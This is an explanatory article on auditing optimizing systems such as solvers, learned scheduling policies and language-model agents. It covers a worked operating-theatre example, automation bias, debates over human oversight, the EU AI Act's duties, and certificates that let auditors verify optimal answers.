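# Auditing optimizing systems in hospitals, logistics and markets when people cannot follow their reasoning

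## What is an optimizing system, and what does an audit of one check?

An optimizing system is software that chooses an action or plan by seeking the best score on criteria that people have stated or the software has learned. Hospitals use such systems to schedule operations in theatres, delivery firms to route vans, trading firms to place orders, and sellers to set prices. The mathematics is fairly old. One branch, linear programming, became prominent during the Second World War, when planners in the United States and the Soviet Union applied it to problems from wood production to the allocation of air forces (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023, *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*). Auditing an optimizing system means checking it independently, using evidence, against stated requirements. This is difficult because the system may have compared more plans, or acted faster, than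 any person could follow.

### A hospital with 24 theatre hours

In its standard form, an optimization problem is to find the plan x that makes some quantity f(x), called the objective, as large as possible while meeting certain conditions, called constraints. Some problems make the objective as small as possible instead, as when f is a cost. A plan that meets all the constraints is feasible, whether or not it is the best one. A solver is a program that searches for the best feasible plan.

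Suppose a hospital has 24 hours of operating theatre time and 6 bed-days to allot, where a bed-day is one bed for one day. Patients are waiting for two kinds of operation, and the hospital has scored the benefit of each.

| | Theatre hours | Bed-days | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation A | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Operation B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Available | 24 | 6 | |

In the model, a is the number of A operations and b is the number of B operations. The goal is to make 5a + 4b as large as possible, subject to 6a + 4b ≤ 24 and a + 2b ≤ 6, where a and b are whole numbers, zero or greater.

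The best plan is four A and no B. It takes 4 × 6 = 24 theatre hours and 4 × 1 = 4 bed-days, so it is feasible, and it scores 20 points. A short separate argument proves that no feasible plan scores more. Three A and two B would score 23, but that plan needs 26 hours and 7 bed-days, which the hospital does not have. The best plan leaves two bed-days empty, and no B patient has an operation.

### From data to outcome

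The 6 hours for operation A are an estimate, forecast from staff records of how long past operations took. The solver treated that estimate as fixed and returned a plan. A theatre manager then approved the plan or changed it to fit in an emergency, and patients did or did not get their operations. The usual sequence is data, prediction, optimization, human action and outcome. A fault in one step can spoil the result even when every other step works as its designers intended.

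Checking each step in a chain of decisions separately can miss unfairness in the chain as a whole. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, studied chains in which people drop out along the way, such as a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. They showed that even a two-step chain can be arbitrarily unfair when each step is fair to individuals, because the second step compares only the people who passed the first. A hospital has the same structure, since referral decides who reaches the waiting list.

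Audits have mostly examined single components. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. Their own search, which closed in November 2024, began with 4,259 documents and ended with 58 on audits that examine how the parts of a system fit together and fit their surroundings. Nearly two thirds of the 58 propose or conceptualize an approach rather than apply an existing one, so the literature offers more guidance on how to audit a whole system than evidence of what happens when someone does.

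Two papers offer practical starting points. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes tracing the flow of data that leads up to a decision, so that an auditor can see which component or organisation to examine. *End-to-end Auditing of Decision Pipelines*, by Laufer, Pierson and Garg, follows more than 100,000 requests from New York residents about potentially hazardous trees through the city's successive decisions on whether to inspect and whether to do the work, and tests each decision for unequal treatment. Its preliminary results include disparities between census tracts in resources and scheduling.

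### Three kinds of system

The hospital could give its theatre problem to three different kinds of software. All three might return four A and no B, but an auditor would have very different material to examine in each case.

A solver works on a written model. A person can read each line of the objective and the constraints, so an auditor who doubts the 6 hours or the 5 points can point to the line that contains that number.

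A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, produced by training rather than written by a person. The training software tries actions on many simulated or recorded cases and adjusts the rule towards higher scores. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (2025) trained such a policy to rearrange a day's operations as emergencies arrive. In a simulation that drew its parameters from hospital data and earlier literature, the policy cut average waiting times and surgical delays compared with simple scheduling rules and conventional optimization benchmarks. The researchers had to analyse the policy's behaviour to discover that it grouped similar procedures to save set-up time. An auditor can read the score used in training, but the rule itself is a mass of numbers that people cannot readily interpret.

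The newest kind of optimizing system is the language-model agent, a language model that works towards a goal in steps, such as reading files and writing and running code. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of test problems for such agents, includes one that resembles a realistically sized version of the theatre example. The agent must schedule or defer each of 36 operations, assign the scheduled ones to 12 blocks of theatre time, and choose their order and start times, while emergencies and durations are uncertain. The objective adds up penalties for deferral, lateness, overtime, idle time, overflow in the recovery area, and poor results in the worst scenarios out of 12. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (2026) compares a scheduler built on a language model with optimization methods and with a clinic's past scheduling.

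What an auditor can examine depends on how the agent made the schedule. If it wrote a mathematical model and ran a solver, the auditor can read the model, though it may not match what the hospital asked for. If the language model produced the schedule directly, the auditor has only the instruction, the log and the schedule. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026), a survey, describes research in both directions. One team trained a small language model on 120,000 examples to solve factory scheduling problems itself, while another used language models to design scheduling rules that ordinary software can apply.

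These categories overlap somewhat. *A Reinforcement-learning-based Column Generation Algorithm for Integrated Operating Room Planning and Scheduling* (2026) uses learning inside column generation, a solver technique that adds possible schedules to the model a few at a time. For a hybrid like this, it is useful to find out which component ultimately determines whether a plan is feasible.

### What counts as an audit

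ISO 9000:2015, a standard from the international standards body ISO, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria (definition reprinted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* entry). Independence means that the auditors are not responsible for what they check, so an organisation can audit itself if it keeps the roles apart. Customers, certifiers and regulators can also audit it from outside. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders tend not to see internal audits of AI as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

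This definition depends heavily on the criteria, because nobody can audit whether the theatre plan is "good" until someone has said what it must satisfy. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow many sorts of criteria, including laws, published standards and an organisation's own policies.

People who write about AI often use the word "audit" more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about the developers of the most capable AI models, but its vocabulary is useful here. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or characterising a system. The audits it proposes include both. In our example, an auditor would verify the claim that the plan scores 20 points and evaluate how the plan treats B patients.

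Routine monitoring differs from an audit in that it needs no independent party and ends in no judgement against criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Monitoring* entry gives the ISO definition: determining the status of a system or process, generally at different stages or times. A screen that shows each day's theatre overruns is monitoring. Audits are weaker in that they happen only now and then, often after something has gone wrong. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers the word "assurance" for this reason, to suggest continuing improvement instead of occasional inspection. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want findings reported with the conditions under which they hold, and monitoring to detect when those conditions change. A finding about the theatre plan would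 no longer hold as soon as a new technique shortened operation A.

An audit also differs from an explanation. An explanation makes a decision understandable to someone, whereas auditability, as Verma and colleagues use the term, means that a system can be independently checked against standards, whether or not anyone can explain how it works inside. The two help each other, but either can exist without the other. For example, a B patient might receive a clear account of why the list has no room for her that is based on incorrect operation times.

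### Six questions about one plan

The theatre plan is small enough to pull apart the things that an audit might check:

1. Are the data right?
2. Does the plan obey the rules?
3. Is it the best plan under the model?
4. Is the objective the right one?
5. Who bears the cost?
6. Was the plan carried out?

Small errors in the data can overturn the plan. If operation A really takes 7 hours, four of them need 28 hours, which is too long, and the best feasible plan becomes two A and two B, for 18 points. Optimization also tends to favor options whose benefits are overestimated, since it treats an overestimated benefit the same as a real one. Laufer and colleagues give the example of investment portfolios, where the standard method systematically gave too much weight to the assets whose returns analysts had estimated least accurately. Sometimes the figure is accurate but measures the wrong thing.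 Laufer and colleagues cite a study of a risk tool that health services used on 200 million Americans a year. The tool predicted future health costs as a stand-in for health needs, and because Black patients had historically had less access to care, it recommended extra resources for too few of them.

An auditor can most easily check whether the plan obeys the rules in the model. It uses 24 of the 24 hours allowed and 4 of the 6 bed-days, which anyone can confirm without knowing how the solver works. It is harder to check whether the hospital has rules that nobody wrote into the model. For example, the two-line version leaves out the surgeons and anaesthetists that the *ORAgentBench* problem includes.

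A plan described as "best" is at most the best under the model, and sometimes it falls short of that. Solving a large problem exactly can take too long, so modellers often use a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every plan the original allows and usually others, such as a plan that includes half an operation. They may also use an approximation algorithm, which guarantees a score within a known factor of the best. Both methods are respectable, but Laufer and colleagues object to calling the result optimal without reporting the relaxation or the guarantee.

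No calculation can show that the objective is right. Someone decided that A is worth 5 points and B is worth 4, and if they had given B 6 points, the best plan would have been two of each. It also matters whether a value enters the model as part of the objective or as a constraint. Laufer and colleagues point out that a constraint gives no reason to do more than the minimum. If the hospital adds a rule that at least one B patient must have an operation, the best plan becomes three A and exactly one B. They make the same point about a city's transport, where a private operator that maximizes profit subject to a required level of access may serve poor districts quite differently from an agency that maximizes access subject to a budget. They add that the model alone cannot show whether its designers left a value out carelessly or on purpose, so to find out, an auditor has to look at the people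 and circumstances behind it. Any decision is also the optimum of some problem, they note, so a hospital that had already decided to drop operation B could write a model that recommends dropping it.

This plan leaves the B patients untreated. If the hospital solves the same problem every week and enough A patients keep arriving, the B patients will go untreated every week, although no single week's model contains a decision to stop treating them. Staff may also be affected, because a plan that fills all 24 hours turns any overrun into overtime. Laufer and colleagues trace this kind of neglect partly to the habit of modelling an organisation as one decision-maker with one set of interests, and partly to which choices modellers include in the decision. Here the model treats the 24 hours as fixed. With 28 hours, the hospital could treat four A patients and one B patient and would use the two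 empty beds, but someone else decides how long the theatre stays open, so the model doesn't include that option.

To check whether staff carried out the plan, the auditor needs to compare it with an audit trail, a time-stamped record of the inputs, the decisions, the software versions and every human intervention. If an emergency took over the theatre and the last A patient went home untreated, the hospital performed three operations worth 15 points, and even a flawless check of the model would not reveal this.

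## Why can people not simply review the decisions?

An operating-theatre manager can check a plan for four operations in a few minutes. Such a check is impractical for most optimizing systems, for one or more of five reasons: the system acts too fast, it makes too many decisions, its decisions depend on one another, nobody can read its rules, and the rules keep changing. Distinguishing these obstacles helps because a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

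### Too fast, too many

A trading program can send and cancel orders in well under a thousandth of a second, while a person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light. A person can therefore review an order only after it has taken effect, and can at most stop the next ones. Even that requires noticing the problem in time, and trading firms have missed warnings from their own systems.

Volume is a different problem. Each decision could wait for a reviewer, but there are too many decisions for the available reviewers. Suppose a delivery firm assigns 50,000 parcels to vans overnight and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. The review takes about 417 hours, which is 52 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Firms usually employ fewer reviewers than that, and those reviewers hurry. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben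 Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, says oversight fails partly because overseers have tight schedules and many cases to get through. The firm could review a sample instead, but a small sample will usually miss a rare fault.

### Moving one case moves others

Sampling single decisions also assumes that a reviewer can judge each one alone, but scheduled cases share theatre hours, beds and staff. The manager can't simply add a B patient, because four A patients and one B need 28 hours. She has to remove an A patient, which leaves three A and one B, for 19 points instead of 20. On a real list, removing that patient may also free a surgeon who cannot do the B operation, so a third case has to move. The reviewer therefore can't tell from the B patient's file alone whether leaving her out was right, and has to compare whole plans.

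There are too many possible plans to check each one. Twenty operations in a single theatre can be scheduled in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer checking a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to try them all, and adding one more operation would make that 21 times as long.

Solvers manage by ruling out large groups of plans at once. The usual method is called branch and bound. The solver first solves a relaxation, here one that permits fractions of an operation, and the score it gets is a ceiling on what any real plan could score. It then splits the problem into parts and finds a ceiling for each. It can drop a part as soon as that part's ceiling is no higher than the score of a real plan it already has. For the theatre example the whole log might look like this:

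| Step | Plans under consideration | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 21 (3 A, 1.5 B) | Not a real plan, so split on B |
| 2 | Two or more B | 18 (2 A, 2 B) | Real plan, best so far |
| 3 | At most one B | 20.67 (3⅓ A, 1 B) | Not a real plan, so split on A |
| 4 | At most one B, at most three A | 19 (3 A, 1 B) | Real plan, new best |
| 5 | At most one B, four or more A | 20 (4 A, no B) | Real plan, new best, nothing left to search |

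This log accounts for every feasible plan and is short enough for a person to work out a reason for the decision from it. Plans with a B operation score at most 19 points, and the hospital can get 20 without one.

On a problem the size of the one in *ORAgentBench*, which has 36 operations, the log can contain a huge number of such lines. No single line explains why a patient's operation has to wait. Her postponement follows from all the lines together, because the solver had to rule out every part of the search where a better plan could have included her. The order of the lines is also partly arbitrary, since with different settings the solver might have split the problem by surgeon instead of by day and reached the same plan through an entirely different log. No particular split can therefore be the reason she is waiting. She probably wants to know which rule or competing patient kept her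 off the list and what would have changed the result, which someone would have to work out separately.

### Rules that nobody can read, and rules that change

A learned policy may leave no log of alternatives, because it can go from inputs to action in a single calculation. Consider a neural network that takes in 50 facts about the state of the operating theatres, passes them through two layers of 128 units each, and chooses among 10 actions. It is tiny by current standards, but it contains 24,330 learned numbers, and most of them play some part in most decisions. A reviewer who wants to see how the policy treats emergencies cannot look up a rule for them, because training did not produce a separate one.

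The remaining obstacle is that a routine update can overturn a plan, just as an error in the data can. If the hospital revises its forecast for operation A from 6 hours to 6.1, four A operations no longer fit in the available time, so one A patient loses a place and one B patient gains one. Retraining a learned policy can change all 24,330 of its numbers at once, so a reviewer's sense of the mistakes it tends to make may no longer be useful.

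Reviewers' behavior also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then moved back towards their old habits. A hospital that tests its approval process in the month of the launch may therefore learn little about how the process will work two years later.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

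Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), a standard account of why algorithms are opaque, gives three reasons. The first is secrecy, where a firm or state hides how its system works. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is complexity, by which Burrell means a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning at scale and the way people reason. One of her examples is a network that recognises handwritten digits without dividing the job into steps a person would use, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed loop.

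The distinction matters because disclosure deals with secrecy and hiring an expert deals with lack of skill, but neither makes the digit network readable. Burrell was writing about machine learning, but Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that a system written entirely by hand can have thousands of intersecting rules, more than anyone can hold in mind. Even one readable rule can have unexpected effects when applied to real data. Their example is a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may disadvantage women who take maternity leave.

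Solvers don't fit neatly into Burrell's classification of opacity, because even an expert with public code and a two-line model may be unable to follow the search. Speed and volume also prevent review, but they are not forms of opacity, since someone who understood a trading program perfectly would still be too slow to approve its orders.

### Kroll's reply

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) rejects the idea that some software is beyond understanding. People can understand a system by examining what its makers wanted it to do, how they built it and why they chose that design over others. They can also measure its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll thinks critics focus too much on the mechanism. An advertising company may be unable to explain why someone saw a particular advertisement, but it knows well enough whether the system makes money because it chose to measure that. He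 argues that inscrutability is a choice that a system's controllers make, and that deploying an inadequate system is malpractice.

This works rather well on the theatre plan. An auditor would ask who set the points for each operation, what other scores they considered and why they rejected them, and how the hospital knows that the plan does what the hospital wanted. The auditor would learn more about the plan from the answers than from the five-line log, and a few months of outcomes would show that B patients never get an operation.

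The reply therefore handles volume well, since nobody has to read every decision to measure results across thousands of them. It handles unreadable rules fairly well too, provided the tests resemble the conditions in which the system will work. To handle change, Kroll recommends regular measurement. He also argues that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, so that an investigator can reconstruct what it did.

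The reply does much less to address speed. Knowing a trading program's purpose may help a firm choose limits to build in beforehand, but it does not give anyone time to stop a bad order. The reply also only partly addresses interdependence. Outcomes show how whole plans perform, which may satisfy a regulator, but a patient who wants to contest her own postponement is still not given a reason she can dispute. Kroll accepts this to some extent. He is sceptical of a right to individual explanations, partly because such a right does not address unfairness between groups, which only shows up in aggregate.

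Kroll also makes concessions that weaken the word "always". Reviewers generally do not get the design records they need, and he calls poorly documented development "remarkably common". Audits of inputs and outputs can never guarantee to uncover a system's whole mechanism. In practice, then, whoever holds the records can understand the system, if anyone kept them. His argument also assumes that people build software for a specific purpose. That is true of a solver or a trained theatre policy, but less true of a general-purpose language model that a hospital uses for scheduling, because its developer may never have thought about operating theatres. Kroll's argument would then apply to the hospital, which judged the model fit for the job and should be able to show why.

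### Asking a person to approve

The common remedy is to put a person in charge of the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the usual terms: a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It adds that existing oversight models were designed for classifiers, which produce one output at a time for a person to review. A schedule is harder to approve than a single classifier output.

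The main worry is automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's advice. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (errors of omission).

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports the experiment closest to scheduling. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, worked on rerouting problems with one of three randomly assigned tools. The simplest tool let pilots sketch routes and calculated fuel and arrival times. A more capable one also found the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The most automated one proposed a route before the pilot asked for anything.

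In one problem, the computer recommended a poor route between two severe thunderstorms that might well have merged, because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Each group had 10 pilots. One pilot chose that route in the group with the sketching tool, three in the group that could ask for routes, and four in the group that received the proposal unasked. *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, which appears to report the same experiment, describes one design as having caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. That compares four pilots with one, and if the tools made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 15% of the time.

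Nine of the 10 pilots in the most automated group worked out routes in more than one direction before choosing, so they were not accepting the computer's proposal blindly. Several of them tried a western route, rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence on its last third, and fell back on the computer's route without weighing how uncertain the forecast around that route was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. The tools also helped. In an earlier problem, four of the 10 pilots who could only sketch routes chose a direction that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel, and three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds.

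More recent experiments mostly concern single judgments. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The 560 include the cases in which the advice was good, so the 7% does not measure how often experts give in to wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

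A standard way to measure how far advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a theatre manager thinks an operation will take 8 hours, the system forecasts 6 and she settles on 7, the weight she gave its advice is (7 − 8) ÷ (6 − 8) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Using a statistical model built on a similar idea, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and for more under time pressure. They note that a weight of about a half is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent. But giving advice that much weight does harm when people continue to do so after the advice has gone wrong.

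The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI, and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This seems especially relevant to scheduling, where a manager can approve a day's list with one click but may have to rebuild the day to reject one line of it.

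People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test errors of omission. Neither a high nor a low override rate therefore proves that oversight is good, though a nurse who overrides a schedule may have information that the software lacks.

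### Green's argument against oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policies from around the world. Twenty, like Article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs everything. Discretion often makes matters worse. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, often more harshly for Black defendants than for white ones with the same score. "Meaningful" oversight usually involves explanations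 and warnings, but explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. These problems reflect an old irony of automation, in which an organisation buys a system because it outperforms the staff and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green also concludes from this that oversight policies do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the people who chose the system to the person using it. When police in Detroit arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

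The evidence for the first part of the argument is strong for risk scores and similar predictions about individuals, but it is less clear that it applies to schedules. A planner who knows that a surgeon is on leave can correct the plan without being better than the system at prediction. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He expects some improvement from better design, such as making people decide before they see the recommendation. The pilots who sketched their own routes did something similar, but drafting a separate schedule for 36 operations every morning seems less practical for a manager.

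Green would keep both algorithms and human overseers, but under institutional oversight. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he would rely mostly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it as planned. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. This process suits a public hospital better than a trading firm, which has no comparable body to give approval.

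### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act keeps human oversight as a central safeguard. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

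Green's evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. The power to reverse an output also helps little if the reviewer would have to rebuild the whole schedule to use it.

Whether a scheduling system is high-risk depends partly on what it schedules and what data it uses. Annex III of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. That could cover delivery software that gives better routes to drivers who rarely refuse work, but probably not software that uses only addresses and van sizes. The list also includes systems that dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. It does not name routine theatre scheduling, securities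 trading or ordinary retail pricing. A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. Under a separate rule, AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, including some medical devices, is also high-risk.

A conventional solver may fall outside the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. A learned policy clearly meets the Act's definition, but it is less clear whether a solver does. Two hospitals with identical theatre plans could therefore have different legal duties if one used a learned policy and the other a solver.

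These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the Annex III systems, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

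## Can an auditor check an answer without following the search?

An auditor can often check a solver's answer without following the search. The statement that four A and no B is the best plan makes two claims: the plan is feasible and scores 20 points, and no other feasible plan scores more. The auditor can check the first claim with a little arithmetic. The second is harder to check because it covers every possible plan. For this, a solver can write a certificate, a record that lets a separate, simpler program check the claim without repeating the search.

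### Why feasibility is the easy part

Each extra operation multiplies the number of possible plans but adds only a little work to checking any one plan. To check a plan for 36 operations in 12 blocks of theatre time, an auditor adds up the durations in each block, at most 36 in all, and compares each total with the block's time limit. Rules about surgeons or recovery beds require more sums of the same kind.

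Rounding can still cause trouble, because most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits, and so accept plans that break a rule by less than a small tolerance. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) gives the test used by the open-source solver SCIP, which measures the violation relative to the size of the numbers involved. A theatre list that overruns by a fraction of a second is harmless, but a tiny violation can matter when the model multiplies it by a large number. Suppose a modeller writes the rule against operating in a closed theatre as "hours ≤ 1,000,000 × open", where "open" should be 0 or 1. A solver that treats 0.000001 as 0 could then schedule an hour of surgery in a closed theatre. An auditor should therefore check the plan that staff will carry out rather than the solver's unrounded numbers.

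### Two weights that limit every plan

The theatre plan must satisfy 6a + 4b ≤ 24 for theatre hours and a + 2b ≤ 6 for bed-days. Multiply the first rule by 0.75 and the second by 0.5, then add them:

0.75 × (6a + 4b) + 0.5 × (a + 2b) ≤ 0.75 × 24 + 0.5 × 6

The left side simplifies to 5a + 4b, which is the score, and the right side is 21. Every plan within both limits therefore scores at most 21 points. This holds even if a and b are not whole numbers, so it also covers plans with fractions of operations. One such plan, with three A operations and one and a half B, scores exactly 21.

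Other weights can also give a ceiling. Let p be the weight on each theatre hour and q the weight on each bed-day. Neither can be negative, and the weighted sum of the hours and bed-days each operation uses must be at least its points, so 6p + q ≥ 5 for A and 4p + 2q ≥ 4 for B. If the weights meet these conditions, no plan can score more than 24p + 6q. For example, p = 1 and q = 0 meet them, but they show only that no plan can score more than 24.

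Finding the weights that give the lowest ceiling on the score is itself a linear program, called the dual of the original. Duality theory guarantees that if a linear program has a best score, the lowest ceiling from the dual equals it. As Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) point out in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, a claim about a linear program is therefore easy to certify with one plan and one weight per constraint. The proof is equally valid however the solver found the weights, even if it guessed them.

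The weights also measure how much the best score would rise if a limit were raised. In the version with fractions, another theatre hour adds 0.75 points, at least for small changes. If the theatre opened for 28 hours, the same weights would give a ceiling of 0.75 × 28 + 0.5 × 6 = 24. A plan of four A and one B scores exactly 24, so the weights prove that it is the best plan for 28 hours.

### Closing the last point

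With 24 hours, the plan's 20 points are still one short of the ceiling of 21. Requiring whole numbers closes this gap. Every real plan has either at most one B or at least two, and each case has its own ceiling.

| Line | Statement | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6a + 4b ≤ 24 | Theatre hours | Nothing |
| 2 | a + 2b ≤ 6 | Bed-days | Nothing |
| 3 | b ≤ 1 | First case | Assumption |
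| 4 | 5a + 4b ≤ 20⅔ | ⅚ × line 1 + ⅔ × line 3 | Line 3 |
| 5 | 5a + 4b ≤ 20 | Round line 4 down | Line 3 |
| 6 | b ≥ 2 | Second case | Assumption |
| 7 | 5a + 4b ≤ 18 | 5 × line 2 − 6 × line 6 | Line 6 |
| 8 | 5a + 4b ≤ 20 | Lines 5 and 7 cover every plan | Nothing |

In the first case, multiplying the theatre rule by five sixths gives 5a + 3⅓b ≤ 20. Since b ≤ 1, ⅔b is at most ⅔, and adding this gives 5a + 4b ≤ 20⅔. A plan made of whole operations has a whole-number score, so it scores at most 20. In the second case, multiplying the bed rule by five gives 5a + 10b ≤ 30. Since b ≥ 2, 6b is at least 12, so subtracting 6b from the left side and 12 from the right gives 5a + 4b ≤ 18.

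These eight lines and the plan are a complete certificate. The branch-and-bound log for the same problem also needed a split on the number of A operations, which rounding makes unnecessary here. An auditor can check every line with a pocket calculator, without knowing which solver was used or in what order it explored the plans.

The same method can prove that no plan exists. If the hospital insisted on at least one A and three B, then a + 2b would be at least 7, but the bed rule allows at most 6. A manager told that the software can't find a plan could ask for such a proof, because failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists.

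### VIPR, for models that mix whole numbers and fractions

The table follows the layout of VIPR, a certificate format that Cheung and colleagues designed for mixed-integer programs, in which only some quantities must be whole numbers. A VIPR file contains the problem, the plan and a list of statements, each derived by a weighted sum of earlier ones, a rounding step or a split into cases. The format turns the solver's branching search into this list, which a checker reads from top to bottom while tracking the assumptions each line depends on.

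The VIPR certificate format has few rules so that people can write checkers without being experts on solvers. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023), for example, formally defines a valid VIPR certificate and uses general-purpose logic solvers to check one. The alternative would be to prove that the solver's own code is correct, which *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) describes as unrealistic for software of this size and complexity. A certificate shows only that one particular answer is right, but that is usually what an auditor wants to know.

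Certificates for linear programs are always short, but Cheung and colleagues note that short certificates may not exist for whole-number problems. They tested 107 benchmark problems. On the 39 easier ones that SCIP solved both with and without certificates, checking took about 11.5 seconds on average, against 48 seconds for solving, and the files averaged 34 MB after a clean-up program had removed unnecessary lines. One file shrank from 10 GB to 8 kB because the first ceiling was already tight, so the proof needed almost none of the remaining search, which had served only to find the plan.

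Organisations that use ordinary solvers mostly cannot get certificates that others can verify, because virtually all available mixed-integer solvers rely on floating-point arithmetic (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). SCIP 10.0 adds an exact mode that does produce them, but it is slower. On a standard set of benchmarks with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 cases, compared with 342 for the default mode, and took roughly ten times as long. A hospital could still run its usual solver each night and give the auditor a sample of old problems to solve again in exact mode, though some of them might never finish.

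A SCIP certificate also leaves out presolving, which simplifies the problem before the search. Presolving may discard feasible plans, even some of the best ones, as long as at least one best plan remains. VIPR cannot express such steps, so the certificate proves only that the answer is optimal for the simplified problem. SCIP separately records a check that the final plan is feasible in the original problem, but this check does not rule out that presolving discarded a better plan.

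### DRAT, for questions of logic

A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. People use it for optimization by asking questions such as "is there a plan worth 21 points or more?" The solver can prove a yes by producing such a plan, but to prove a no it has to show that every choice fails.

The usual format for such a proof is DRAT. It lists the clauses (statements joined by "or") that the solver learned during its search, and ends with a clause that nothing can satisfy. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) explains that the designers of DRAT made proofs as easy as possible for solvers to write, but as a result, checking them takes a lot of computation. Usually, a fast but unverified program first adds hints to the proof, and then a checker that has been mathematically proved correct checks the result. Errors in the first program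 do no harm because the checker tests its output against the original formula.

Competition rules helped spread this practice. The annual SAT competitions have required solvers to produce proofs for over a decade, according to *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2025). Mixed-integer solvers, which hospitals and delivery firms are more likely to use, have no comparable tradition.

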